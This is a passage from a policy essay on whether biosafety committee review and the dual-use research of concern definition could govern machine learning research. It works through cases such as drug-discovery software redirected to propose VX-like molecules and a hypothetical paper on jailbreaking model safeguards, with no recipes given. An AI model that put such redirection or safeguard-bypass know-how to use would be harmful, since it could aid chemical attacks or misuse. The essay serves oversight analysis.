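The differences in the last row were small enough to be due to chance. Among respondents at institutions with one biosafety or biosecurity specialist, 20% said their institution reviewed experiments outside the policy, compared with 56% at institutions with five or more. But institutions with more risky research probably hire more specialists, so the extra staff may not be the cause of the broader review.

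About 70% of respondents who described how they divided their time spent at least three-quarters of it on biosafety. Fewer than one in ten spent that much on biosecurity, which includes preventing theft and deliberate misuse. This suggests that institutional biosafety committees have less experience with deliberate misuse, the most important concern in publishing machine learning research.

Survey respondents were judging their own workplaces, and only 44 from for-profit institutions answered the question about extra reviews. The low rate at companies is therefore more a warning sign than a firm estimate.

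A second study explains more about why institutions apply the same rules differently. In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) analysed a two-day workshop held in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024. The 45 participants included biosafety officers, IBC chairs, compliance staff and researchers. They discussed the 2024 dual-use policy, which had not yet taken effect, in 16 small-group sessions and two larger ones. Gillum, Knight and Vogel then coded more than 200,000 words of transcripts by theme.

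Participants mostly supported the policy's aims but did not know how to apply it. One complained that it did not define key terms such as "directly" and "reasonably". Some asked whether a risk mitigation plan meant changing the organism, restricting publication or cancelling the work. One participant's IBC had stopped preparing because colleagues expected funding agencies to issue instructions. Another participant expected PIs to become "wordsmiths" who described their projects to avoid review, leaving only a "paper regulation".

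The organizers invited the participants, so the workshop cannot show how common these problems are. The three studies by Gillum and Vogel cited here also share an NIH grant, so they are not fully independent of each other. The complaints are still specific and believable. They are much more about judging misuse than about ordinary containment, for which IBCs have numbered levels and long lists of organisms sorted by danger. A machine learning committee would have to start with judging misuse, which is harder, and would have no such lists to work from.

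### NIH's plan to strengthen the committees

In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines and took comments until 19 October. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would extend IBC oversight from recombinant research to all biomedical laboratory work with biohazards, including toxins, prions and unmodified microbes that cause human disease. At institutions that receive any NIH money, it would also cover work that NIH does not fund. It would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

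A comparison table from NIH (2026) lists the main changes for committees. A senior official would have to promise in writing that the institution will comply, and NIH would approve this assurance for four years at a time. Institutions would post a current list of IBC members online instead of sending NIH a list each year. They would also post all incident reports, including those on minor accidents that do not go to NIH. Committees would have to use a standard form for their minutes. The requirement for two outside members would stay, according to *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary by the research-training provider CITI Program.

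To save time, the draft would let one member or a small group approve certain low-risk experiments for the whole committee, which the current rules do not allow. Participants in consultations summarized by NIH (2026) supported the idea for some research but warned that committees would need enough capacity for their new responsibilities. ABSA International (2026), a biosafety association, also supported more professional IBCs and asked NIH to avoid duplicating existing rules.

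Delegated review would be especially useful in machine learning, where a full committee could not meet about every minor experiment. IBCs can be slow. At William & Mary, a university in Virginia, researchers must submit a project that needs full review four weeks before the meeting or wait for the next one.

However, the draft would not have IBCs review computational research. It covers work "in laboratory settings" that involves biohazards, so a team that designed proteins entirely on a computer would probably fall outside it.

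### What a machine learning committee would inspect

Machine learning has no accepted equivalent of the four biosafety levels, but some experiments have something to contain. If a model can run programs and use the internet, a committee could check which systems it can reach, which passwords it has, who can copy its weights, and whether someone can monitor it and shut it down. These checks for accidents during the research resemble an IBC's inspection of a laboratory.

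Many machine learning papers involve no such danger while the team is working. A new training method may run safely on an ordinary computer and still help someone build a harmful system after publication. The committee would then have to review the paper, code, data and weights planned for release, which is an IRE's job. Checking the security of the team's computers would do little to help it assess that risk.

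Finding the right expertise would also be a problem. An IBC can usually tell from the organism and the procedure which specialists it needs. A committee reviewing a general-purpose model might need people who understand software security, chemistry and fraud as well as machine learning. Few universities could keep such a group together for occasional cases.

IBCs that lack expertise can bring in outside consultants, and *Innovation in biosafety oversight* describes a Harvard agreement that lets one institution rely on another's IBC. A small machine learning department could similarly draw on the expertise of a larger university's committee, though the reviewers would know less about the team and its equipment.

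### Independence and confidentiality in companies

A company that the NIH Guidelines do not otherwise cover can follow them voluntarily, and NIH relaxes the conflict-of-interest rule for companies that do. Committee members who work for the company may vote on a project in which they have a direct financial interest, as long as they are not involved in the project, but outside members with such an interest may not.

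This exception would matter a lot at a company that sells a machine learning model. Many employees own shares, so the strict rule could disqualify most of the staff who understand the model. The exception would let them vote on a release that could make them richer. On a five-person committee, three employees could outvote the two outsiders.

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) might be able to make decisions without its outside members present. The NIH Guidelines do not say how many members must attend, and many IBCs require only a simple majority. NIH recommends that at least one outside member attend, but does not require it. A company committee would be more independent if it could not vote without outside members present, and if a majority of those outside members had to agree to any release. The company would also have to give up the power to dismiss outside members over a decision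 it disliked.

Outside members could see confidential work if they signed nondisclosure agreements. Companies already share secrets with auditors and outside lawyers on similar terms. Outside members would need access to test results and failed experiments, because they could not review much from only a summary chosen by the product team.

A machine-learning committee would find it harder than an IBC to keep a public record. An IBC can withhold a trade secret and still name the organism, because knowing that a laboratory studies plague does not usually help an attacker. In machine learning, even a short description of a new weakness might help others find it. The committee could publish its members' names, its vote and its general reasons first, and release the rest later. Until then, the public would have to trust the outside members.

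### A paper on finding software flaws

In a hypothetical case, a university team has built an agent, a system in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps. The agent reads a program's source code, looks for security flaws and writes a short attack to confirm each one. The team wants to test it on widely used free software, then publish a paper and the agent's code.

NIH (2026) has drafted a form for biosafety committee minutes that covers each project's details, risks, training, conflicts of interest and vote. A machine learning committee could follow much the same order.

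1. **Registration.** The team lists the language model, the tools the agent can use, the software it will examine, the computers it will run on and everything the team hopes to release.
2. **Conflicts and expertise.** One member helped build the agent, so she answers questions but does not vote. Nobody else on the committee knows much about software security, and the chair brings in a consultant from another university.
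3. **Containment.** The consultant notices that the test computers can reach the internet, so a confused agent could attack a real website. The committee tells the team to test copies of the software on an isolated network. It also limits who can see the list of unfixed flaws.
4. **Publication.** Software developers could use the agent to find and fix their own mistakes, while criminals could use it against programs whose owners are slow to install fixes. Warning developers about the flaws in the paper would not protect them from the flaws that the agent finds next.
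5. **Vote.** The committee approves the tests on condition that a safety officer checks the network first. It postpones the decision on releasing the code until it has seen the results.
6. **Minutes.** The public version names the researchers and members and explains the conditions. It leaves out the names of the affected programs until their developers have fixed them.

The procedure works well for the tests, where a knowledgeable outsider found a practical problem that the team could fix easily. It is much less helpful for the fourth step. An IBC has no rule for weighing the developers' benefit against the criminals', so another committee could read the same file and allow the team to release everything.

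The approval could also go out of date. If the team replaced the language model with a stronger one two months later, the agent might find more serious flaws or behave differently on the network. Gillum and Vogel describe a similar problem in biology, where staff, materials and methods change between formal reviews and the risks change with them. The machine learning team should have to report a new model before using it, just as a biologist would submit an amendment.

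### The case for local review

The strongest argument for local committees is that their members know the work. Gillum and Vogel argue that the risk of an experiment depends on the particular organism, method, building and people. Distant officials rely on standard forms, which can miss how a laboratory really operates. In the invented example, a national reviewer might have accepted a form that listed the test location as "secure university computers".

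Local staff can also talk to researchers early and informally. A student who is unsure about an experiment can ask a local safety officer without starting a federal review. The officer's job is often to find a safer way to do the same work, which researchers are more likely to welcome than a late refusal.

But closeness also makes it harder to object. Biosafety staff at a meeting in Arizona in March 2026 told Gillum and Vogel that raising concerns could damage their relationships at work and reduce their influence. As a result, they might soften, delay or withhold a warning. The institution also has a reason to approve projects, because it benefits from grants and famous results. Gillum and colleagues also cite research showing that high-status principal investigators often resist safety rules. A company whose best-known researcher is about to finish a profitable model would put at least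 as much pressure on its reviewers.

Uneven standards between committees may be the more serious objection for machine learning. Coauthors often work at different institutions and could send their paper to the most lenient committee. A virologist would need another suitable laboratory to do the same, while a machine learning team may only need to have a different member submit the form.

These objections are good reasons not to let local committees decide alone whether to release the riskiest results, but weaker reasons to reject local review of how a team runs its experiments, where knowledge of the equipment and people matters most. Even for this narrower job, IBCs depend on NIH to set common containment levels, rule on some of the hardest cases and collect accident reports from all institutions. A machine learning committee would need a similar body to support it. Otherwise, each institution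 would have to invent its own containment levels and would rarely learn of accidents elsewhere.

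## Does the "directly misapplied" test work for general-purpose machine learning results?

A machine learning committee would need a rule for deciding which results call for special care before release. Biologists in the United States have had one since 2012, in the definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC). That definition depends heavily on the word "directly", which works best when a result is close to one recognisable harm. A result about general-purpose models is usually far from any particular harm, although it may make a great many harms slightly easier to cause.

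### The definition phrase by phrase

The 2012 definition, which ASPR reproduces, bases the judgment on "current understanding", meaning what scientists know on the day of the review. Nobody has to restrict work on a soil bacterium believed to be harmless because someone may discover in ten years that it causes disease. The phrase also protects researchers from being judged in hindsight. But judgments go out of date, and in machine learning this can happen within months, since a new model may make an old technique much more powerful.

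The NSABB's draft threshold of March 2006 applied only if it was "likely" that others could misapply the results. By July the NSABB had dropped that word, and its *Draft Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research of Concern* (2006) used "reasonably anticipated" instead. The new wording leaves out unforeseeable results, but a harmful result can count without being probable. The Rotterdam H5N1 experiment would have met this condition before it began, even though its success surprised the team.

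The July draft added the word "directly"; the March version covered results that others might misapply "inadvertently or deliberately". The July draft's footnotes define 15 terms, from "toxin" to "host range", but not "directly". In biology, the word excludes a finding such as which protein a virus uses to enter cells, because an attacker would need a research programme to do anything harmful with it. A list of the mutations that let the virus spread between mammals would leave the attacker much less to discover.

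The U.S. government tried to make this more concrete in its 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which describes results that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". According to a summary by COGR, an association of research universities, this wording was part of the Category 1 test. A reviewer applying "directly" might count the steps between a result and a harm, while a reviewer applying the 2024 phrase might consider how much someone would have to alter the result. The difference matters because a scientist might need years of practice to follow even an unaltered laboratory method.

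The last phrase, "significant threat with broad potential consequences", excludes small-scale harm. A method for making a poison that could kill one person would not normally qualify. The July 2006 draft referred to misuse "with sufficient scope" to threaten national security. The 2024 wording kept "significant" but dropped "broad". Biologists applying the phrase usually think of a single event that spreads, such as an epidemic. Harm from machine learning often accumulates across many separate incidents. For example, a language model can write a million fraudulent emails, each of which may cost one person their savings.

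### The 2026 standard

The United States Government's 2026 policy dropped the misapplication test. Under its definition, research "has the potential" for an outcome if people with relevant expertise would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they are not confident that it will happen. The definition excludes experiments whose outcome experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

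This standard concerns what an experiment will produce, which reviewers can judge without guessing how other people will use the results. Flu specialists have seen many similar experiments and can often make a fair estimate of the outcome. Machine learning researchers could likewise estimate whether a planned model will be able to do a certain task.

The standard is much less useful for the consequences of releasing a general-purpose model. If a million people use a model and one in 100,000 tries to commit fraud with it, there will be ten attempts, so the likelihood of some fraud is far from trivial. The same is true of email and spreadsheets. Reviewers would have to rely on the policy's other condition, "significant negative societal consequences". That condition suits machine learning better than the 2012 wording does, because it lets reviewers add together smaller effects on several parts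 of society, such as health care, farming and energy.

The policy covers a proposal to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer, but rarely the design work itself. The following four cases therefore test the wording of the definition, not what the law requires.

### A drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules

In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, to speak at a conference about how machine learning for drug discovery might be misused. The company had never considered the question. Its MegaSyn software proposes new drug molecules and normally penalises any that seem likely to be toxic.

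For the talk, Fabio Urbina and colleagues made the software reward predicted toxicity and steered it towards compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including VX, other known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known agents. Ekins, the company's chief executive, co-wrote the resulting 2022 paper, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Urbina told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

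The team did not make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how toxic the new ones are. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug-design methods, concludes that the study showed how easily someone could redirect such software, and that this hazard exists whether or not the predictions were right.

Two parts of the definition are easy to apply here. The team could anticipate the result because it was aiming for it, and a new nerve agent could certainly be a significant threat. It is harder to decide whether the result could be "directly" misapplied. In *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2023) described chemical misuse as a chain of steps that each require skill or resources: choosing a method, designing a substance, manufacturing it, testing it and deploying it. The Urbina study helps only with the design step.

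The security scholar Margaret Kosal pointed out in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (2024) that making and safely handling a known chemical weapon is difficult, and that an uncharacterised one is harder still. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay argued that the study did not bring anyone "a single step closer" to an atrocity, because specialists had long known how to reverse such models, a weapon needs many properties besides toxicity, and attackers have no need for anything deadlier than VX.

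On a strict reading, a list of predicted molecules does not meet the test. But the answer depends on who the attacker is, and the definition doesn't specify that. Campbell and colleagues distinguished three groups. Ordinary people with no training could do nothing with the list. A government could do a great deal with it, but could also build its own models. The group in the middle is the most troubling, and Campbell and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A result that an amateur can't use may still help a group fairly directly if it already has chemists and a laboratory.

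The 2024 wording gives a different result. The researchers needed only a small change to redirect MegaSyn, so the "minor modification" phrase seems to fit the original drug-design software better than it fits the paper. The same would apply to many similar programs. *HybridMolGen*, a 2026 paper on another system for generating drug molecules, acknowledges that the same method could produce toxic compounds and describes filtering the output for toxicity. A reviewer could still argue that even altered software only proposes molecules and cannot hurt anyone. Unless that argument is accepted, the test would cover most of a useful field.

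### A more efficient training method

Suppose a team finds a way to train language models for a tenth of the usual cost and wants to publish it. One real example of falling costs is Alpaca, a Stanford model that its developers called "surprisingly small and easy/cheap to reproduce". *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) cites Alpaca and compares such work to the standard biological parts that made genetic engineering easier for amateurs.

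The team can reasonably anticipate that some people will use the method to train harmful models. However, a criminal who reads the paper still has to obtain data and computers, train a model, give it a harmful ability and then find victims, so the method cannot be directly misapplied. Biologists treat comparable advances the same way. Cheaper DNA sequencing helps everyone who works with microbes, including the occasional attacker, but a reviewer would not call a better sequencing machine DURC.

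The answer is clear, but it may miss the most important effect of the four cases. If a model that could run serious cyberattacks cost $10 million to train, and the new method reduced this to $1 million, many more groups could afford one. No single attack would follow directly from the paper, but the paper would have made all of them cheaper. It would also have made every beneficial model cheaper, including those that defend against attacks. Reviewers have no obvious way to add up these effects, and the definition does not require them to do so.

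The 2024 wording does not solve this problem. A criminal could use the published training method without modification, so the paper would meet that part of the test, but the harm would still come from whatever the criminal trained with it.

### A paper on bypassing safeguards

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run filters that check inputs and outputs. Researchers often publish ways around these protections so that developers can fix the weaknesses. In this case, a team has found a phrasing that makes several popular models answer questions they would normally refuse, and the paper includes working examples.

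This is the most direct of the four results. A reader could copy an example into a hosted model and use it the same afternoon without knowing any machine learning. The team can anticipate this with near certainty.

The harder question is whether the threat is significant, which a reviewer cannot determine from the paper alone. If the models behind the safeguards can provide only what is in a school chemistry textbook, the bypass exposes very little. If one of them can guide a novice through most of the work of a dangerous project, the same bypass is a serious threat. A reviewer would therefore have to assess the models too, and that assessment could become outdated when a developer releases a stronger model with the same weakness.

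How people get the model also matters. The developer of a hosted model can repair the weakness, perhaps before the paper appears. The developer of an open-weights model cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. But the bypass is also less useful there, because users who run a model on their own hardware can disable its content filters, as Campbell and colleagues pointed out.

Biology has a close parallel in the software that companies selling synthetic DNA use to check orders for dangerous sequences. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026), researchers showed that protein-design models could produce altered proteins that this software missed. The threat was easier to judge because the software could be patched and the altered proteins were not active enough in laboratory tests. A machine learning reviewer would likewise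 want to know whether the developer can fix a weakness and whether whatever it lets through would really help anyone.

### A genome language model

A genome language model learns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. It can then predict the effects of mutations or write new sequences. Researchers have used such models to help create new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Hanke and colleagues, who work mostly on pandemic risks at Johns Hopkins University, report that this raised concerns that someone could use the same approach to create small viruses that could cause a pandemic.

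This case is closest to the work for which the NSABB wrote its definition, and the wording fits it best. Reviewers can identify the harm and the experts who understand it. "Reasonably anticipated" is fairly easy to apply when developers build a model for one purpose. EVEScape's developers, for example, built it to predict which viral mutations evade immunity, so they could expect it to do that. Hanke and colleagues compare such developers to laboratory scientists, who have to consider what will happen if an experiment succeeds, but acknowledge that the answer is less obvious for a broad genome model with many uses.

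The word "directly" remains hard to apply, because the model produces only a sequence, and someone still has to build the virus and find out whether it works. A strict reviewer could conclude that no genome model ever meets the test, however good its designs become.

The 2024 policy included voluntary guidance that recommended review of computational models "directly enabling the design of" an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. Under this test, a reviewer has to decide whether a model directly enables the design, but not how hard the laboratory work would be. That is a much easier question to answer, although the test also covers models whose designs few people could ever build.

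Suppose next that the developers leave all viruses that infect humans and animals out of the training data. In experiments cited by Hanke and colleagues, excluding viral sequences made a model worse at tasks involving viruses. But anyone who has the open weights can train the model further on viral data, which improves its performance on those tasks. Whether that counts as a "minor modification" depends on who is doing it, since it might take a specialist a short time and be impossible for almost everyone else. A hosted version would be easier to judge, because the developer could refuse to let users retrain it.

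Research in chemistry gives some reason for caution about relying on missing data. Campbell and colleagues, citing the Urbina study as evidence, warned that a model can still extrapolate to harmful compounds left out of its training set. The journal version of their article, *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026), adds that language models working as agents can now automate more demanding scientific tasks. If so, some of the steps that make a result indirect today may soon need less human skill.

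### Grinbaum and Adomaitis's proposal

Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who work at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, would avoid most of these case-by-case judgments. They propose treating research on powerful generative models, including language models, as DURC.

They object that "dual use" is too broad, since even a kitchen knife has good and bad uses, and narrow it by requiring a potential for large-scale harm. In their view, language models meet this condition because they are easy to copy, work in many settings and can imitate people. A model's potential for misuse exists even if a particular user is unaware of it, and some misuses are unforeseen.

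They also consider the objection that pathogens exist in nature while people make language models. They reply that the altered H5N1 viruses did not exist in nature either. Researchers made them on purpose, and biologists still treated the work as DURC.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis then rewrite the NSABB's seven categories one by one.

| NSABB category | Grinbaum and Adomaitis's version for language models |
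|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | People can use models to produce persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks, or to improve attacks they have already planned |
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Models advance faster than countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking software, and put hard-to-spot errors into code, legal texts and medical statements |
| Confers resistance to treatment or helps an agent evade detection | Models behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways, and developers release them without enough protection against copying or attacks that extract information |
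| Makes an agent more stable, transmissible or easy to spread | Models can disguise malicious code or intentions, and produce harmful text faster than people can control it |
| Alters host range | Low costs allow more people and smaller groups to use models maliciously |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | Professions and whole societies come to rely on models, so misuse does more damage |
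| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Models develop unexpected abilities that lead to new kinds of harm, or people use them to apply known attacks in new ways |

Some of these comparisons are useful. The third and fourth rows describe problems that a reviewer could look for in a particular paper, such as a method for hiding malicious code from security software. The fifth row is a reasonable way to think about the cheap training method, which the original definition does not cover.

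Others are much looser. A scientist can alter a virus's host range in an experiment, but a society's growing reliance on language models results from millions of people's choices, and a reviewer cannot find it in one manuscript. Several rows also mix deliberate misuse with errors and side effects. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) separates these by defining dual use in language research to include malicious reuse but exclude unintended harms, such as gender bias in machine translation.

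### A label for a whole field

Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude from these seven comparisons that research on language models and generative AI "can be considered as DURC". A committee with 200 papers on language models could not use this category to select among them, because it covers the whole field. Even a paper on better translation into Welsh might fit the sixth row, because more Welsh speakers would come to rely on the model.

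The original categories did not have this effect because reviewers never used them alone. In the July 2006 draft, the NSABB stated its definition first and then listed the seven categories as subjects deserving "careful consideration". Under the 2012 policy, a project that fell into a category also had to involve a listed agent and meet the definition. Grinbaum and Adomaitis use no agent list and treat the categories as the criteria.

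Their version of the definition is also looser. They attribute to the Fink report a definition covering results that "could be directly diverted and/or pose a threat". Because of the "or", a result could qualify by posing a threat, however indirectly. They state that the NSABB adopted this definition in 2007, but the board's 2006 draft already joined the two conditions by requiring that others could directly misapply the results *to pose* a threat. The looser wording removes the need to show direct misapplication, the step that caused most of the trouble in the four cases.

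People who work on language models have also found broad definitions unhelpful. In a 2022 survey, Kaffee and colleagues proposed a definition that covered "any task" someone could intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose. Of the 48 respondents who completed the survey, 56% agreed with the definition, but a majority found it too vague, and some wanted clearer meanings for "task" and "harmful". The sample was small and almost entirely from Europe and North America, but the complaint closely resembles that of the biosafety staff who wanted a definition of "directly".

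Grinbaum and Adomaitis answer the objection by arguing that the label need not restrict anyone and does not mean that governments should prohibit the research. It might lead only to voluntary commitments or a self-governing industry body. They think the label's main value is symbolic and political, because it would show that society recognises how much language models affect it. They say it would also help divide responsibility among the people involved, including developers, the companies that adapt models, and users. They think researchers should have limited responsibility for what a model later does, much as parents do for their children.

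This position is consistent. They acknowledge that restrictions could hurt open science and smaller research teams, and that benefits are hard to measure for models with no specific purpose. They also blame the limited effect of earlier biology rules partly on unworkable language, such as the instruction to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible".

But a label that applies to everything cannot help a review committee decide which papers to read closely, though it can raise awareness or justify duties that apply to everyone. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mostly recommend general duties: standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers who look for unintended harm, better training data, hidden watermarks in generated text, and clear rules on shared responsibility. They also warn against filtering so much that models produce bland, sterilised language. A government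 could adopt all of this without calling anything DURC. The political argument was also probably stronger in 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. Now that the Act is law, European politicians hardly need a term from biology to draw their attention.

### Possible repairs

One way to make the original test work is to replace "directly" with a comparison, so that reviewers consider how much the result adds to what a person could already do with existing tools. This is roughly how von Csefalvay judged the toxic-molecule study, which explains why his verdict was so mild. The comparison also helps with the paper on safeguards, because a new way around a hosted model's protections adds little if anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards.

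The comparison needs evidence, which may be expensive to gather. A team could give one group of volunteers the new tool and another group only ordinary software and the internet, then compare how well the two groups do on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. A large company can afford such a study, but a doctoral student usually cannot. The result would also depend on whether the volunteers were beginners or trained chemists.

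A less obvious weakness is that the baseline changes with each release. If ten teams each release a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully report that it added very little, even though the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Reviewers could instead compare each model with the tools available on a fixed earlier date, but they would then hold the last team responsible for the progress of the other nine.

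Another way to fix the test is to judge what the team plans to release rather than the underlying idea. The 2012 definition allows this because it covers "products" and "technologies" as well as knowledge. For the genome model, reviewers could decide separately on the paper, open weights and hosted access. For the paper on safeguards, they could approve a general description of the weakness but hold back the working examples until developers had fixed it.

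The toxic-molecule study took this approach. The researchers published their argument and the main numbers but withheld details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see them. The Spiez Laboratory approved the manuscript before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more from it. Ekins says publication took five months. He now thinks researchers should weigh the risks and benefits before they start such work, and in his slides he asks whether the paper should have been published at all.

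Redaction was easier here than for H5N1 because chemists and officials could take the warning seriously without seeing the list of molecules. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022), an account of the conference series, called developments of this kind a "wake-up call". But if von Csefalvay is right that any specialist could reverse a drug-design model, withholding the details protected very little once the idea was public. Redaction fails completely for the training method, because the idea is what the team is releasing and a competent engineer might need only a one-page description to use it.

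The third repair is to keep the test for narrow models. Hanke and colleagues favour something close to this. They argue that developers of many biological models know from the start what a model is for, while worrying capabilities in general-purpose models emerge unintentionally. They would review a biological model before training if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a worrying capability, or if they plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. The first condition requires an agreed list of such capabilities. The second needs less judgment, because developers can check a dataset more easily than they can predict a capability.

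Hanke and colleagues expect these conditions to affect only a small fraction of biological models, so the category would still be selective. It would work well for EVEScape and tolerably for the genome model, especially if reviewers asked what a model was designed for instead of what harm it might eventually cause. But purpose is an imperfect guide. Hanke and colleagues note that a model for designing flu antibodies could also help someone make a virus bind better to human cells.

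This seems the best use of the existing wording, and its limits are easy to see. Developers of general-purpose models would have to rely on tests after training, when they can measure what a model does. Reviewers could then combine the other two repairs, judging each planned release by how much it adds to what people already have. Reviewers would still miss the cheaper training method, because its effects depend on models that other people have yet to train.

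## What could replace the list of regulated agents?

Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, most biologists never had to ask whether their work met the definition of DURC, because the policies covered only projects involving one of 15 listed agents and toxins. Machine learning has no such list, so a review system would need another trigger, meaning a rule for selecting the few projects that reviewers read closely. Policymakers and researchers have proposed basing it on what a model can do, how much computation its training used, or what data it learned from.

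### What an agent list does well

A list gives researchers a clear test. The principal investigator (PI) and the administrator who checks the form both know which bacterium is in the freezer. Neither has to predict the result of an experiment or imagine how a criminal might use it. The check takes a few minutes, and two universities reviewing the same project will nearly always agree.

In 2014 the Office of Science and Technology Policy kept the list short and limited institutional review to a "well-defined subset" of research because such review was new to many universities. Of the 18 comments it received on widening the scope, 11 favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favoured a broader one. Eight warned that expansion would harm research. However, one institution that already reviewed all its recombinant DNA work and all work at the second-highest biosafety level expected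 no extra burden.

One commenter suggested dropping the list and reviewing any project that could produce one of the seven listed effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. The government rejected this at the time but came close to adopting it in 2026.

### Why biology moved away from the list

In a draft report, the NSABB (2023), which advises the government, found that the dual-use policies had worked as intended, but only for a small fraction of the life sciences. It called the list-based approach "inherently less adaptive" than the alternatives and recommended reviewing research on any pathogen or toxin if researchers could reasonably expect the work to produce one of the seven effects. Some institutions had already extended review to all their pathogen research, and the burden depended on how much of that research they did.

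The 2024 policy moved only partly away from a list. It was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), and for ordinary DURC it kept a list but made it much longer. UCLA's *Category 1 List of Agents and Toxins*, a guide for the university's researchers, lists 63 select agents and toxins, plus the pathogens in NIH's top two risk groups, some of which repeat earlier entries.

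Several entries show how hard it is to define a danger by name. One covers a group of toxins only if they contain a particular pattern of amino acids. The milder type of mpox virus counts under Risk Group 3 only if it carries virulence genes from the more dangerous type. Hybrids of the two SARS coronaviruses have their own entry. Even the list depended on judgment in some cases. If a new pathogen had no risk group or recommended biosafety level, the U.S. Government left the institution to work out what containment it needed, and the pathogen was automatically covered if it needed either of the top two levels.

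The 2024 policy used no list of agents for Category 2, the most dangerous research. It covered work on any pathogen if researchers could reasonably expect the work to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) summed up the case against lists, quoting an earlier judgment that pathogen lists are "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. A list is too specific if a scientist can avoid review by moving the dangerous genes into an unlisted relative. It is too ambiguous if one name covers both a lethal strain and a weakened one that laboratories use for teaching. Pannu and colleagues also warned that a list can create a false sense of security, because people stop looking for unlisted dangers. They still considered lists useful for controlling access to whole organisms,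 for example at a border.

A list of known pathogens would miss "mirror organisms", engineered microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life, because they do not occur in nature. According to 虎嗅网, they could in theory threaten all life on Earth. The 2026 policy's ban on making an agent more harmful extends to creating them.

### What biology lost with the list

The United States Government describes the 2026 policy as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, an update for members of a federation of biology societies, Cobb (2026) writes that the new approach centres on the potential consequences of the research.

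Many scientists think the new wording is too vague to apply. ASM (2026), the American microbiology society, called the definitions broad and the penalties high, and found the line between DGOF and potential DGOF "ambiguous as written". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted in 2025 that experts had made the same complaint about the executive order behind the policy.

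Some of the same people had been much happier with the 2024 policy. Lipsitch, who thinks the 2026 policy could turn out too lax or too strict, gave the 2024 one an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of *The New York Times* that it was "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance. Gronvall was also fairly positive, though she said the 2024 policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

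Both policies use the "non-trivial likelihood" standard, in almost identical words. But the 2024 policy also had an agent list for Category 1, and the government published guidance with examples of experiments that needed review. Much of the clarity that Lipsitch praised probably came from the list and the examples rather than from the policy's definition of likelihood. Scientists also have more reason to worry about unclear wording now, because a project that meets the newer policy's definition loses its funding instead of getting a mitigation plan.

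Because the 2025 pause on DGOF research had no agent list, it covered work on the tuberculosis bacterium, which the 2024 policy had excluded by name. Tuberculosis accounts for about half of the projects still on hold. According to 虎嗅网, critics point out that the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, and that some suspended antibody projects have no direct connection to a pathogen. Some of these suspensions may be justified, since a strain that resisted every drug would be a serious threat. But under the 2024 list, a PI could have ruled out Category 1 review for any of the tuberculosis projects in minutes.

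A list of particular models would work badly for machine learning reviewers because models change much faster than pathogens. Plague is still the same disease after a century, while a popular model may have hundreds of modified versions within weeks of its release and a more capable successor within months. The list would also leave out any model that a team had not yet trained.

### Capability categories

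A capability category is a class of things a model can do, such as helping to design pathogens. Pannu and colleagues recommend using these categories to evaluate biological models, which they define as models that learn from biological data or can do significant work with it.

One proposed method is to start with the kinds of experiment that biologists already treat as dual-use and ask what a model would have to do to replace or speed up the laboratory work. Experiments that make a virus more transmissible correspond to a model that can predict or generate more transmissible variants. Experiments that help a virus escape immunity correspond to a model that can design such variants, and work on stronger toxins corresponds to a model that proposes more toxic molecules.

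Reviewing models by capability avoids the main weakness of a list of agents, since the review applies whichever virus the model is working on. It also keeps decades of argument about which experiments are worrying, so machine learning reviewers do not have to start from nothing. However, some of these capabilities were still hypothetical, and of the examples Pannu and colleagues gave, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. Researchers had explored the design of molecules with greater toxicity on computers, as in the study whose model generated the structure of VX.

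Pannu and colleagues would first test for capabilities that could help cause a pandemic, because a disease that spreads can do far more damage than a poison that does not. Ordinary biosafety work, by contrast, focuses more on common, minor accidents. Pannu and colleagues' ranking would place the drug-discovery software from the VX study well below a model that could redesign a flu virus.

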